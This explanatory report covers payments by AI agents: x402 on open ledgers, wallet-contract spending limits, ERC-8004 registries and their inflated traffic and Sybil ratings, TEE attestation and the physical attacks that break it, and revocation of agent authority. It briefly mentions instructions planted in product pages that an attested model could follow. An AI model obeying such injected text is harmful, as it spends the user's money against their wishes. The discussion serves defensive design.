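A wallet company or a bank still has to check a signed permission and release the money. Developers who work with open ledgers, also called blockchains, would give that job to public code that no single company runs. An agent could then pay and trade without approval from Visa, a bank or a state.

In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) argues against gatekeepers. Banks ask new customers for identity documents and card networks ask for a registered business, and an agent has neither. But any program can generate a key pair, which is enough to hold and send money on an open ledger. An agent also can't be shamed or jailed, so Xu wants to replace the fear of punishment with *smart contracts*, programs stored on the ledger that can hold money and release it only when coded conditions are met.

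Xu also argues that card fees are too high for very small payments. A card processor may charge 30 cents plus a percentage, so nobody can sell a single database lookup by card for a tenth of a cent. Some ledgers charge only a fraction of a cent per transfer.

The argument about fees is stronger than the one about documents. The household assistant doesn't need its own bank account, because its owner has one. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* also treats the person or institution behind an agent as the legal principal. It predicts that agents will try out finance on open ledgers first because software can already hold accounts there, but notes that this doesn't make the ledgers safer.

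### How a server asks an agent for money

The main payment method is x402, named after "402 Payment Required", a long-unused reply code in the web's basic protocol. Agents usually pay in USDC, a *stablecoin* (a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar).

Suppose the household assistant wants a price comparison from a data service that charges one cent. Documentation from Circle, the company that issues USDC, describes an exchange that would go like this:

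1. The assistant requests the comparison.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price, the ledgers it accepts and its payment address.
3. The assistant signs an authorisation for one cent and repeats the request with the signature attached.
4. The server checks the payment, usually through a *facilitator*, a company that submits it to the ledger and often covers the ledger's fee.
5. The server returns the comparison with a receipt.

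Polygon, a ledger with its own facilitator, describes this as two round trips with no signup or contract. The data service doesn't need to identify the assistant's owner or check whether the owner wanted the comparison. Any spending limit has to come from the assistant's wallet.

### The household's limits in a wallet contract

A single private key controls an ordinary account on Ethereum, the ledger behind most of these standards. An agent that holds the key can spend everything in the account. The owner can't cancel the key and can only try to move the money out before the agent spends it.

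A wallet contract gives the owner and the agent separate keys with different powers. Acharya (2025), in *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments*, proposes a contract that takes payment requests only from the agent's key and checks each one against the user's rules. The household's version would store both keys, the three shops' payment addresses, the limits, the end date and the month's spending so far. When the assistant requests a $14 payment, the contract would do the following:

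1. Check that the agent's key signed the request and that the permission hasn't expired.
2. Check that the payee is one of the three shops.
3. Check that $14 is no more than $20.
4. Reset the monthly total if a new month has begun, add $14, and refuse the payment if the result is over $200.
5. Save the new total and send the money.

All three shops draw on the same total. Two simultaneous orders can't exceed it, because the ledger applies changes to the contract one at a time. The contract therefore serves the same purpose as ChainIT's shared record without needing a gateway to each bank or card system.

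To dismiss the assistant, the owner uses their own key to sign an instruction deleting the agent's key from the contract. Once the ledger records the deletion, the contract rejects any further requests from the agent, even if the operator does nothing. Earlier payments stand. A thief who had copied the agent's key would also lose access. Until then, the thief could pay only the three shops, within the same limits.

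This is the most convincing part of the open-ledger approach, and it doesn't depend on letting unknown agents register. It requires shops that accept stablecoins. The contract, like a bank's approval code, can't show whether the right goods are in the basket.

*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that only two of the 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI or agents were final. It also describes two standards that wallet contracts can use, ERC-4337, which lets a contract serve as an account, and EIP-7702, which lets an ordinary account run contract code. Using them together creates vulnerabilities that neither has alone.

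### What ERC-8004 records

A wallet contract limits what an agent can spend but doesn't help it choose a seller it has never dealt with. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three public registries to help with that choice. The standard went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, with some changes from the early drafts. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works in practice.

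An operator registers an agent by sending a transaction to the *identity registry*, which creates a numbered token. The token points to a file, usually stored elsewhere, that lists the agent's name, description and service addresses. The token's owner can change the file or sell the token.

After a job, a customer can post a score to the *reputation registry*, with labels such as "uptime" and an optional link to proof of payment. The customer can later withdraw the score, but it stays visible, marked as withdrawn. Anyone can attach a reply, for example to show that the agent gave a refund.

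The *validation registry* is for independent checks. The agent's owner asks a chosen validator to examine a piece of work, perhaps by rerunning the job or checking evidence from trusted hardware.

| Registry | Who can write to it | What a reader can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Anyone can add an agent; its owner or the owner's delegates can change the entry | Whoever controls this token published this file | Who that is, and whether the services work |
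| Reputation | Anyone except the agent's owner and the owner's delegates | This address posted this score | Whether the reviewer ever used the agent |
| Validation | The validator that the owner chose | This validator recorded this result | Whether the validator is competent and independent |

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* says that registration can't guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless. In a forum discussion of it, an AI developer objected that a registration doesn't fix which AI model the agent uses. An operator could therefore switch to a worse model and keep the old scores. Someone who bought the agent's registration token would also get its scores.

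Validation could help with both problems, but Xiong and colleagues found no validation registry operating on the three ledgers they studied. Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry* lists only the identity and reputation contracts on Base, a cheaper ledger built on Ethereum.

### Most registered agents offer nothing

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026, and fetched the files that the registrations pointed to. Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents, or 7%, had a valid file that listed at least one service. The share was 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base. More than half of the Ethereum registrations pointed to no file.

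Many of the rest were copies. About 99,000 agents had usable descriptions, but they shared only 14,530 different texts, and the 50 most common covered 77% of those agents. Copies may still be real agents, because a platform may register a similar one for each customer. One account linked to a platform had passed 6,909 of its 6,975 tokens on to different addresses.

OB-David found in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* that 95% of agents on Ethereum had no recorded clients by 9 June. A commenter replied that agents may do much of their work off the ledger. These agents may therefore not be inactive, but a buyer who checks the registry still finds no record to rely on.

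*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 386,665 identities across 26 ledgers on 3 August, using figures from a public registry service. Its totals for Ethereum and Base are lower than those Xiong and colleagues found in May, so comparing the two studies doesn't give a reliable growth rate.

### How much of the payment traffic is real

Between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026, agents and other programs made 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, tried to work out how many were between independent parties. They identified the payments using a marker that USDC leaves on the ledger and a list of 30 known facilitators. They then traced where the paying wallets got their money and where the recipients sent it.

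| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group of wallets | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Internal: payer and recipient belong to the same linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | 16.82% |
| Unattributed: the researchers found no link between payer and recipient | 15.02% | 29.09% |

In one internal group, 337 wallets that had each received $40 or $50 from the same source made 31.6 million payments to a single hub. The hub returned 98% of the money to that source.

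Some public rankings count payments, which gives operators a reason to inflate their numbers. Facilitators made it cheap to do so by covering the ledger fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that fees for all 136.7 million payments came to only about $356,000. The largest lasting fall in traffic began on 1 January 2026, the day the main facilitator started charging per payment, although some of the largest groups of wallets were also winding down around then.

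Ling and colleagues estimate genuine trade at between $187,861 and $20.3 million, or roughly $670 to $72,000 a day. The lower figure counts only unattributed payments to services in a public catalogue, so it leaves out private services. The upper figure includes everything they couldn't prove fictitious. Some internal payments may come from real customers whose wallets are managed by a platform. Even the lower figure could include payments between parties whose connection the researchers missed.

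Recent traffic is small, even with artificial activity included. Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million payments on Base in 30 days, worth $639,049, or about $21,000 a day. They found 84,314 sellers but only 16,892 buyers.

### Cheap identities and bought ratings

Anyone who can register one agent can register many and have them praise one another, which security researchers call a *Sybil attack*. To look for such attacks, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to the address that first funded it and flagged reviewers who shared a source. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Some may be innocent, because a legitimate platform can fund many customers' wallets from one account. But the largest groups also gave many agents the same scores and labels, which looks much more like automation. Without the flagged reviews, 86.8% of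 rated agents on Base would have no feedback left.

*ERC-8004* stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by using a new wallet. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average of the ratings, and the deployed contract allows almost any number as a score. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one new rating of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm* moves the average to *t*. For example, an agent with ten ratings averaging 80 needs one rating of 190 to reach 90. If the contract capped scores at 100, the agent would need ten perfect ratings, which would cost about three cents on Base.

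The standard's designers expected buyers to choose which reviewers to believe, and other companies to build better scores from the public records. They never intended the plain average to decide whom to trust. Their plan is reasonable, but the records are poor, since at least 98.7% of feedback on each ledger had no evidence of a payment or a completed task. Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring such evidence, using medians and making influential reviews more expensive.

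In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) at Circle propose ignoring reviews and building ratings from payments. Suppose the household assistant has paid a price-data service $5, and another buyer has paid that service $3 and a coupon service $4. In the simplest version, this chain of payments gives the coupon service a rating of 3, the smallest of the three amounts. A fraudster who wanted the same rating for a fake coupon service would have to pay the real price-data service $3 and wouldn't get it back.

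Ramji and colleagues tested a more elaborate version on payment data for 813 buyers, with simulated attackers. Manipulating the ratings cost 20% of what those buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% under a standard method based on similar buyers. For 23.6% of buyers, the method's top-ranked provider was the one they paid next, compared with 3.7% when providers were ranked by number of customers. But fooling someone who has spent only $1 could still be cheap, and a new buyer has no payments to start from. The method also assumes that the fraudster doesn't control any service the buyer already uses.

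*AgentValve* (2026) relies on spending caps instead. Honest agents limit how much they will risk on a group of strangers, and the group can't raise that limit by adding false identities. This seems safer than trying to perfect a score, because a buyer who misjudges a seller can lose only a limited amount.

### No refund and nobody to sue

Customers can usually dispute a card payment, but an x402 payment is final once the ledger records it. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) adds that the buyer can't verify that the facilitator is working correctly. Few people would care about losing one cent on a bad price comparison, but many would want to dispute a $14 payment for an empty box.

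Developers' usual reply is *escrow*, in which a contract holds the money until the seller delivers. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) proposes refundable payments for orders that arrive later. Escrow works well for some computing jobs, because the contract can check a mathematical proof of the result. But the contract can't detect whether a parcel arrived, so it has to rely on a courier, the buyer or a paid judge. Ramji and colleagues note that a judge's fee can far exceed the price of a one-cent purchase.

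If escrow fails, the buyer may have nobody to pursue, because a key alone doesn't identify its holder. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) distinguishes an agent's identity in the registry from a lasting economic identity, and concludes that *ERC-8004* provides only the first. An operator could build up a good record, cheat on one large order and return under a new key.

A deposit that the operator loses after proven misconduct would discourage cheating if it were larger than the potential gain. But someone has to judge the misconduct, and a large deposit would keep out some of the small developers whom open registration is meant to help. An operator could also publish a credential that names its company, and cautious buyers could ignore agents without one. The registry would still be open to everyone, but agents that wanted expensive orders would face much the same identity checks as on a card network.

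## Engineers who require hardware proof of the software

An agent's signature doesn't show which program produced it, so an intruder who alters the household assistant on the operator's servers can still sign orders with the assistant's private key. Hawkins (2026), in *Attested Payment Authorization for Autonomous Agents*, points out that existing protocols tie a payment to the user's consent, the operator's identity or possession of a key, but not to the running program.

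Some engineers therefore want payment companies to require proof that the program controlling the key is the one somebody reviewed. The proof has to come from hardware, because an intruder who can alter a program can also alter what it reports about itself.

The usefulness of hardware proof depends on who enforces the user's limits. If a bank or a wallet contract enforces them, the altered assistant can still spend only $20 at a time at three shops. If only the operator's software enforces them, the intruder can remove them, so proof of the software is much more useful.

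### From a measurement to a payment

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. Current server versions, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. They encrypt its memory, so the company that runs the physical server can switch the virtual machine off but isn't supposed to be able to read or change its contents.

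*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles involved when a TEE proves which software it holds. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published it as an informational document, not a standard, but Hawkins and others build on its terms. The *attester* is the machine whose software is in question. The *verifier* judges the attester's evidence, and the *relying party* decides what to do with the result. An *endorser*, usually the chip maker, vouches for the hardware, and a *reference value provider* supplies the values that approved software should produce.

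If the household assistant ran in a TEE, a payment might go like this:

1. A reviewer approves a version of the assistant and publishes its hash. The reviewer is the reference value provider.
2. The operator loads the assistant into the TEE. The processor computes a hash of what it loads, called the *measurement*.
3. The assistant generates a payment key pair inside the TEE, and the private key never leaves.
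4. When the assistant wants to pay $14, the payment company sends it a nonce. The processor puts the nonce, the measurement and the assistant's public key into a report, and signs the report with a separate key that the hardware protects.
5. The verifier checks that signature against the chip maker's certificate, and compares the measurement with the reviewer's hash.
6. The payment company, as relying party, accepts the payment if the verifier is satisfied and the attested key signed the order.

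Another company could instead hold the payment key and release it to the assistant only after the verifier approves the report. Birkholz and colleagues describe the same arrangement for a company that sends customers an encrypted AI model and releases the decryption key only to devices that pass verification. For payments, generating the key inside the TEE is safer, because a key that has been anywhere else may have been copied.

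The machine often measures its software in stages. Permanent code measures the program that starts the operating system, that program measures the operating system, and the operating system can measure applications such as the assistant. If the chain stops at the operating system, an intruder could replace the assistant without changing any measurement, so the payment company needs to know which software the hash covers.

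Attestation can also stop a thief who runs a genuine copy of the assistant. The copy would have the right measurement, but it would generate its own key, and the user's permission is tied to the original's key.

### A draft that ties spending to one program

Hawkins published a detailed design for such payments in August 2026, as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF. The central document is a permission that names both a key and a program. For the household, it would contain roughly the following:

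| Field | The household's version |
|---|---|
| Key | A hash of the public key that the assistant generated in the TEE |
| Program | The expected measurement, what it covers and how the hardware computes it |
| Limits | 2,000 cents a payment and 20,000 cents in any 30 days |
| Payment company | The one company that keeps the running total |
| Payees | The three shops |
| Expiry | A date in the near future |

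Some of these choices fix problems in other designs. Amounts are always whole numbers with a stated scale, so one company can't read another's cents as dollars. The draft requires all purchases under a total limit to go through the same payment company, because otherwise three companies could each allow $200. The total covers a rolling period rather than a calendar month, so the assistant couldn't spend $200 on 31 October and another $200 the next morning, as it could with a separate AP2 mandate for each month.

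The draft makes the payment company, not the shop, responsible for checking the permission. Before it releases any money, it has to establish that:

1. the attestation is genuine, and contains the nonce that the payment company chose for this payment;
2. the attested key is the one in the permission;
3. the assistant generated the key inside the TEE, and the key could never leave;
4. the measurement exactly matches the approved one;
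5. the key signed the payee, the amount, the payment system and an identifier for this purchase, which the payment company accepts only once;
6. the payment is within the limits, including the running total;
7. the permission hasn't expired;
8. a public log contains the permission, and whoever issued it may spend from this account;
9. the log contains no later statement that replaces or cancels it.

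The payment company has to refuse the payment unless it can complete all of the first eight checks and, normally, the ninth. This is the safer rule, but an outage at the verifier or the log would also stop legitimate payments.

All nine checks could still pass for a payment the reviewed program hadn't decided to make, if the TEE accepted signing requests from another program on the operator's servers. Hawkins forbids this, but a payment company couldn't detect it from the signature or the attestation. It would have to rely on the operator's assurance, or on a reviewer who had looked for that weakness in the code.

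The draft also leaves each payment system to decide how to check that the issuer controls the account. It doesn't replace the user's consent or define an identity for the agent. The public log can show that a permission existed before a payment, but not that the payment company carried out the nine checks.

This was an individual draft, not a standard, and it lasted less than a month. The first version had eight checks. One reviewer, Tiago Pinto, found eight problems serious enough to block it, and Hawkins rewrote much of it. Hawkins dropped the draft on 27 August. The *Notice of Discontinuation* (2026) refers readers to IETF and x402 working groups that had taken up the draft's ideas. A payment company therefore can't adopt the draft as an agreed specification, but it is still a clear account of what such a specification would need.

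Hawkins wrote that no deployed system consulted an attestation before releasing funds, but that may be slightly too strong. Acharya describes Shade, a system on the NEAR ledger that verifies an agent's code and requires several independent TEEs to approve a transaction. A single altered copy of the agent couldn't pay, because the others would refuse. Hawkins also runs a payment facilitator whose key exists only inside an Intel TEE, although it doesn't implement the draft.

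### What the measurement covers

A correct measurement shows that the processor loaded the approved program. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's design, and Hawkins both warn that it doesn't show the program is correct. If the approved assistant sometimes orders 22 boxes instead of two, it will still do so after passing this check.

The measured program may also not be the part that chooses what to buy. Many agents are ordinary programs that send questions to a language model on another company's servers. The measurement would cover the household assistant's program but not that model. If the maker replaced the model, the assistant might start choosing different tablets while its measurement stayed the same. The operator could run the model inside a TEE as well, which some of Nvidia's AI chips support, but for a commercial model the operator would need the maker's cooperation.

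An attested model still reads text that arrives after the processor's measurement. A product page can contain planted instructions, and reading them changes neither the program nor the measurement. If the model followed them, the resulting order would still be signed with the attested key.

Updates are a more practical problem. An operator that released a new version every week would need 52 approved measurements a year, and under Hawkins's draft the user would have to issue a new permission for each. Few users could judge whether to approve a new hash. If the operator issued the permissions for them, it would be approving its own updates, and the attestation would show only that the operator had intended to run this version. An independent reviewer would be better but would have to examine every release, so an urgent security fix might have to wait while the faulty version kept passing attestation.

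Most of these difficulties shrink if the TEE protects only the small program between the AI model and the payment key. AP2 already puts ordinary code there, and attestation would show the payment company that an intruder hadn't removed it. This code could be short enough for a reviewer to read in full, and it would rarely need to change. The model could run anywhere and change every week, but it couldn't get a signature on an order for $21. Hawkins similarly argues that if the approved code decides whether a payment is allowed, attestation shows that nobody has quietly replaced it. This seems the best use of TEEs in agent payments, though the code would still sign an order for the wrong $19 item.

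### Attacks that need access to the server

A remote intruder poses a different threat from a technician with physical access to the server. Since 2025, researchers have shown several times that someone who controls a server's software and gets brief physical access to the machine can defeat its trusted execution environment (TEE) with cheap equipment.

The Battering RAM attack, published in 2025, used a $50 device against servers with an older type of memory. SecurityWeek reported that no software or firmware update could fix the weakness. TEE.fail followed that October and worked on servers with Intel's and AMD's latest designs. It also broke the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, according to SecurityWeek. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) puts the cost of such attacks at under $1,000.

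*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes another attack, which uses parts that cost $159. On Intel's TDX, the attack can make a virtual machine with a hidden back door produce a valid attestation for a trusted program. A payment company that relied on this attestation would accept payments from the altered program. The effect on AMD's design is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

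Intel and AMD consider these attacks outside what their products are meant to prevent. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) did not change the company's earlier position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no plans for a fix. Both companies gave the same reason after DDRop. Intel has also recommended physically guarding servers and noted that a memory setting on some processors adds protection. AMD has made at least one exception. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for a different flaw that required physical access, although AMD considered that flaw out of scope too.

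Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is exactly what TEEs are supposed to protect against. Customers buy TEEs so they don't have to trust the company hosting the server. De Meulemeester and colleagues list several ways an attacker could gain physical access, including by working at the data centre, tampering with equipment before delivery, or using a government order.

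The manufacturers' position is easier to defend as a technical limit than as a reason to trust a cloud company. As *AMD SEV-SNP* explains, the company that owns the building usually also runs the software that manages its servers. AMD's design assumes that this company may misuse the software but will not tamper with the machines.

A remote intruder who alters the household assistant can't carry out these attacks. An operator that rents a server in somebody else's well-guarded data centre can't either, unless it has help inside. But an operator with a server in its own office can, and so could a fraudster who set up as an operator. Attestation therefore protects a payment company much better against a break-in at an honest operator than against a dishonest operator that owns its hardware.

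Some attacks need no physical access, but manufacturers can usually fix those. *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported a flaw that let whoever controlled a server run their own code inside a protected virtual machine. AMD had released updates for most affected processors in 2025. *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* (Tom's Hardware) reported another flaw, called Fabricked, that let a malicious cloud host forge attestations on AMD servers. AMD issued firmware updates for it as well. A verifier should therefore check that the machine is running the right program on current firmware.

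A genuine attestation can also come from a different machine than the one the user is connected to. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. An attacker could therefore obtain card details that a user sends to what looks like an attested assistant. The risk should be smaller for a payment company that follows Hawkins's design, because the attested key signs the payee and the amount, and diverting the connection doesn't give the attacker that key.

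### Proving who guards the machine

An ordinary attestation doesn't show where the server is or who can open it. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) thinks that waiting for a robust hardware fix is currently unrealistic, and proposes that verifiers check who manages the machine.

Each processor has a unique number. Under Sakurai's scheme, an organisation that guards its servers, such as a cloud company or a bank, signs a certificate for the number of each processor in them. The verifier checks the attestation as usual, then checks that the number in it matches a certificate from an organisation it trusts. If a fraudster runs the assistant on a server at home and attaches a cloud company's certificate, the numbers differ and the check fails. The organisation can cancel the certificate when it sells a server.

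In Sakurai's tests the extra check took about five milliseconds. On one Intel system it lengthened verification by 36%, which implies that the ordinary check took about 14 milliseconds. On another, which used Microsoft's online verification service, it added 4.5%. These times exclude producing the attestation and sending it to the verifier, but the delay is still negligible for a routine purchase such as dishwasher tablets.

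Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, while AMD's version is mainly for cloud companies. *Proof of Cloud* uses a separate security chip, or a software version of one, to tie a virtual machine to a cloud company's hardware. Sakurai cites times of 300 to 550 milliseconds for that step and argues that the extra component gives attackers another target.

All these schemes depend on the organisation keeping attackers away from its servers. They can't detect a dishonest technician at a trusted cloud company. They also bring back identity checks, because the payment company has to decide which organisations it trusts to guard a server. A small developer could satisfy the payment company by renting a machine from one of these organisations, but not by using a computer at home.

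### Proofs of computation and signed logs

Engineers who don't want to rely on chip makers have proposed mathematical proofs, challenge periods and signed logs. These differ from attestation in what they establish as well as in cost:

| Method | What it can establish | What it depends on | Cost or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The processor loaded an approved program | The chip maker, and whoever guards the machine | Milliseconds to check |
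| Zero-knowledge proof | A particular AI model gave this answer to this input | Mathematics | 150 seconds per token for a fairly small language model |
| Challenge period | Nobody has shown the answer to be wrong | At least one honest checker | A wait before the answer is final |
| Signed log | Somebody recorded this payment | Whoever keeps the log recording every payment | Very little per payment |

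A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone confirm that a computer did a calculation correctly without repeating it or seeing the private data used. For an agent, it could show that the operator used the promised model and didn't alter its answer. Unlike an attestation, it would remain valid even if the operator fully controlled the server.

Language models make such proofs very slow. Xia and colleagues report a system that needs 150 seconds for each token (a word or part of a word) from a model with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). If the household assistant used 100 tokens to decide on a box of tablets, the proof would take more than four hours. Another system takes just under 15 minutes to prove one full pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Proving times have fallen fast for smaller models. One system took 88 seconds to prove the result of a well-known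 image classifier, and a newer one takes 2.2 seconds. But many agents use much larger language models than these. A proof would also not show that buying the tablets was sensible.

Zero-knowledge proofs are more practical for checking limits. Acharya proposes that the agent prove it has a permission signed by the user and that the price is within the limit, without revealing the limit. A shop would learn that the user allowed a $14 purchase, but not that the agent could have paid $20. The proof only has to cover a signature check and a comparison of two numbers, so it is far easier to produce than a proof of a language model's output. Acharya doesn't give measurements.

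Under a *challenge period*, everyone accepts the model's answer unless, before a deadline, somebody recalculates it and shows that it was wrong. Xia and colleagues cite a system that can do this for models with seven billion parameters on ordinary PCs. It takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but somebody has to do the checking. The payment would also have to wait until the deadline, since finding an error later wouldn't bring back money already sent. A household could wait a day for tablets, but an agent buying a one-cent price comparison needs the answer at once.

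*Signed logs* cost the least, but they help mainly after a payment. In Hawkins's draft, the payment company hashes each payment's amount, payee, time and permission together and keeps a list of the hashes. The permission's issuer or an auditor can demand the list and compare the total with the limit. Anyone who knows a payment's details can compute its hash and look for it in the list.

Suppose the assistant has spent $204, but the payment company leaves one $14 payment off its list. The list adds up to $190 and looks complete. The shop that received the $14 could discover the omission, but it has no reason to look because it has been paid. Hawkins acknowledges this weakness and suggests using records that the payment company doesn't control, such as those of the system that moved the money. On an open ledger, those records are already public. For a card payment, the user could compare the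 list with the bank statement, but only if the agent's spending is easy to separate from the rest of the household's.

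## Can authority be withdrawn before more money is spent

Suppose the household's owner dismisses the assistant on the twelfth, when $80 of the month's $200 is left. Banks, card networks, agent makers and protocol designers all say the owner should be able to cancel its authority to spend the rest. This is fairly easy when the system that records the cancellation also releases the money, as with a wallet contract or a separate card number from the bank.

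Withdrawing authority is harder when one company issues a permission and another acts on it. A shop can check a signed mandate without contacting the user, so it can keep accepting one that the user has cancelled. Somebody has to tell the shop, or the wallet company that pays it, about the cancellation before the next order.

### How browsers find out about cancelled certificates

Web browsers have had the same problem for decades. A shop's site sends the browser a certificate in which an issuer vouches that a public key belongs to that web address. If a thief steals the matching private key, the issuer can revoke the certificate, but any browser that hasn't received notice of the revocation will still accept the thief's copy of the site as genuine.

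The oldest method is a *revocation list*. Each issuer publishes the serial numbers of the certificates it has revoked for browsers to download. Mozilla's *CRLite*, an account of how the Firefox browser now checks certificates, puts the total at about 3,000 lists and 300 MB. No browser downloads all of that every day. Google's Chrome receives a hand-picked selection of about 1% of the four million revoked certificates. About half of all revocations come without a stated reason, so the dangerous ones are hard to pick out.

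With a *live status check*, the browser asks the issuer about each certificate as it connects. In Firefox, this typically delayed the connection by a tenth of a second. It also revealed to the issuer which site the visitor was opening. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates, handled about 340 billion such requests a month at their peak in 2025 and switched the service off that August. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives visitors' privacy as the main reason and the effort of running the service as another.

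Live checks also had a worse weakness, which engineers call *soft-fail*. Most browsers connect anyway if the issuer doesn't answer, according to *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025). A thief who can block the browser's request can get past the check. Websites could prevent this by fetching a recent signed status themselves and using a certificate that told browsers to require one. But very few Let's Encrypt subscribers asked for such certificates, according to the company's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*. By then the industry's rule-making forum had made live checks optional and revocation lists compulsory, as heise online's *Schedule published* reported.

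Firefox now uses a *compact status list*. Mozilla compresses all four million revocations into downloads that average 300 kB a day, a thousandth of the size of the full lists. The browser checks each certificate on the user's device, so nobody else learns which sites the user visits. The median time to set up a connection fell from 56 to 40 milliseconds as Firefox moved most of its checks to the new list. But the browser updates the list only every 12 hours, so a thief may still have half a day to use a stolen key after its certificate is revoked.

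Let's Encrypt has turned to *short lifetimes* instead. It admits in *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert* that revocation "doesn't work very well". Since January 2026, any subscriber has been able to get a certificate that lasts 160 hours (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). These certificates expire so soon that they carry no address for checking revocation. But the vast majority of Let's Encrypt's certificates still last 90 days, and industry rules won't cap lifetimes at 47 days until March 2029 (Let's Encrypt, *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*).

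Expiry also protects people who never cancel a permission. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) followed 675,000 certificates that had outlived their domain names, contacting the servers daily for six months. Some servers were still presenting a certificate for a name that now belonged to somebody else. Households will presumably be just as careless and stop using an assistant without withdrawing its permission to spend.

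### Why payments are easier to check, and who can cancel

The record on the web looks discouraging, but payments have some advantages. A browser may open hundreds of connections in an hour, while the household assistant makes about 14 purchases a month. Banks already check card payments live before approving them, and another tenth of a second would hardly matter. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) also treats the delay of a live check as acceptable in most cases, because it allows authority to be revoked at short notice.

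When a shop checks whether a permission is still valid, the effect on privacy depends on who answers. A bank learns nothing new, since it sees the shop's name anyway. If the company that issued the mandate answers, it learns about every shop the agent visits. The company could avoid this by publishing a compact list for shops to download in full. The list needs only one bit per permission to show whether it is still valid, so a list of a million permissions takes 125 kB. Expiry dates help to keep such lists short because, as Bucci and colleagues point out, a company can delete its record of a revoked permission once the permission would have expired anyway.

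Payment companies still have to decide what to do when a check fails. Refusing every order, as in Hawkins's draft, would stop legitimate payments, while approving them all would repeat the browsers' mistake. Companies could compromise by approving only small orders until the check works again and counting them against the user's limit.

Users may also be unable to cancel directly. *Managed TLS Under Migration* describes website owners who can't readily revoke a certificate because a hosting platform obtained it for them and controls the key. Under AP2, a user whose operator signed the mandates could be in a similar position, and would have to ask the operator to revoke them even after dismissing it. Revocation can also affect other users. Revoking a certificate that covers several websites affects all of them. Similarly, if thousands of households' assistants sign with one key, a card network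 that removes the key from its directory to stop one assistant will stop them all. The user needs a separate permission for each agent, and a way to cancel it at the bank or wallet company without the operator's help.

### An alert can arrive without stopping anything

An issuer doesn't have to wait for other companies to ask. It can push an alert to each of them as soon as the user cancels. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide what has to happen next into six stages:

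1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. It puts a signed alert in its outgoing queue.
3. The receiving company acknowledges the alert.
4. The receiving company verifies and stores it.
5. Every gateway that controls the agent's requests starts to refuse them.
6. No forbidden action takes effect during a set period afterwards.

An issuer may see only the first three or four stages and report success. Liu and colleagues tested what can go wrong after that, using eight gateways, four behind each of two receivers, and 225 actions that would write a file or a database record. They blocked the link between one receiver and its four gateways. The receiver acknowledged and stored the alert, but all 112 actions that went through its gateways still took effect, compared with none when the link worked.

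The result was identical in all 30 rounds of two separate runs. The share was almost half because of how the researchers divided the actions between the gateways, so it doesn't measure how often alerts fail in practice. But the result shows that an issuer can hold a genuine delivery receipt while the agent keeps acting.

In another test, an AI agent chose its own actions after the revocation. With the link blocked, the gateways allowed 344 requests, which changed files or databases 145 times. With the link working, they refused all 31 requests. Liu and colleagues also tested rules for declaring a revocation complete, using eight constructed cases. A rule that relied on the stored alert wrongly declared success in seven of them. A rule that waited for confirmation from the gateways did so in five, because it didn't check whether anything had got through.

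A gateway that loses its connection can't receive alerts. It could refuse any agent whose permission it hasn't confirmed recently, but then a network fault would also block legitimate purchases. Short-lived tokens involve much the same trade-off.

### How much an agent can spend after the user cancels

Suppose an agent's access token lasts *T* minutes, and the issuer renews it on request unless it knows that the user has cancelled. The issuer learns of the cancellation *d* minutes after the user acts. In the worst case, the agent renews its token just before the issuer finds out, and the new token lasts another *T* minutes. An agent that makes *v* purchases a minute can therefore make up to

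*N* = *v*(*T* + *d*)

purchases after the user cancels. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest the same calculation for any agent that works from stored permissions.

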